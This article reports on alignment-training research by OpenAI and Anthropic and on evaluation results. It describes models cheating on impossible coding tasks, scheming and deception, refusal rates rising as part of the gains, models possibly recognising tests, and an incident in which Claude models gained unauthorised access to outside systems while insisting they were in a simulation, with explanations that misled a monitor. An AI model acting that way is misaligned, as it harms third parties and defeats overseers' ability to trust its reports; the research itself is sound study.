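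These cases replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data, and a comparison model received the same amount of training without them. The researchers then tested both models on 53 evaluations built independently of the practice cases, covering deception, cheating, health advice and other matters. The model trained on the practice cases did better on 44, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. It also did at least as well as the comparison model in science, mathematics and programming.

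In the most demanding version of the experiment, all the new cases were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects, and one declined significantly. The average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. When the researchers instead left health and science out of the new cases, the model improved on health questions.

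The model trained on the new cases was also harder to instruct into behaving badly. When the researchers told each model to act as a bad medical adviser, this model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14. Both models responded about equally well to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so training on the new cases had not just made the first model ignore instructions.

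Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues controlled for this by comparing only the cases in which neither model refused. The new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But the difference almost disappeared on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning, so the gains on those two may have come mainly from refusals.

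It is also unclear how unfamiliar the evaluations really were. A test of cheating at code looks nothing like a medical conversation, but both may depend on a general tendency to be honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated, and one common factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, more than chance would explain. If good behaviour does have such common causes, a model may do well on a new problem because good behaviour there has the same cause as it did on an old one. Similarly, an AI weather model could forecast Dubai's record rain because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

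### Whether grading criteria carry principles

The grading criteria in the OpenAI study contain principles too, so its results don't simply favour examples over principles. The researchers define fairness, for instance, as applying standards that would still look fair if the people involved swapped places. A language model turned this general principle into specific criteria for each case. The model in training was not shown the principle. It received only scores, and had to learn what the high-scoring answers had in common.

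Anthropic produced its advice data in nearly the same way. Claude took sections of the constitution, invented cases to which they applied, and wrote answers that followed them. The trained model then learned from these answers, which are both examples and explanations. The two methods therefore differ in how much of the principle they give the model in words. Anthropic's documents state the principle outright, its advice applies it to a case and explains why, and OpenAI's scores only indicate which answers satisfy it.

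One of OpenAI's controls shows that the scoring criteria mattered and that training on difficult situations was not enough by itself. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but scored it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model scored for beneficial traits improved on seven.

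The control shows that the choice of principle matters. It does not show that principles work better than examples, because "be helpful" is also a principle. Measuring what the general traits contribute would require another comparison, in which people who had no list of traits wrote separate criteria for each case.

Nobody has compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods on the same model with the same tests, so their percentages do not show which is better. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining principles and demonstrating good behaviour worked best together. They also warn that their methods would probably not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

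### Tests that models may recognise

Developers wrote most of these evaluations, so the evaluations can have the same gaps as the training data. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's tests of blackmail and similar temptations, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests do not cover.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training came before the blackmail scenario was public, so the models could not have read about it. They could still have noticed that a scenario looked contrived.

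Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed the problem with 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products. The model with the new cases did better on 14 of them, which is good evidence that it had not merely learned to spot artificial tests. But its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, while the overall figures imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. Recognising tests could explain some of the difference, though the two groups of evaluations also measure different things.

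The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, can do more damage. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

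In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Copies of the model shown the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task.

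Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its production models since Opus 4.5, and all four incidents involved later models. Those models had presumably learned that harming other people's systems is wrong. But a model that has learned this principle can still cause real harm if it concludes that nothing around it is real.

The incidents also show that a model's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why it acts. Anthropic reported in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation, but later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. This is a problem for any method that trains models to give good reasons, because a model could learn to write them without acting on them. Mythos 5's explanations also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1 per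 cent of the model's actions with access to the explanations and about 50 per cent without it.

Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, but training on a wider range of situations reduced it. These included tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for stopping. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

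Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. None had set a task with no permitted solution in surroundings that showed signs of being both simulated and real. The company has since added such tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test cannot show whether they would have stopped if the systems had been real.
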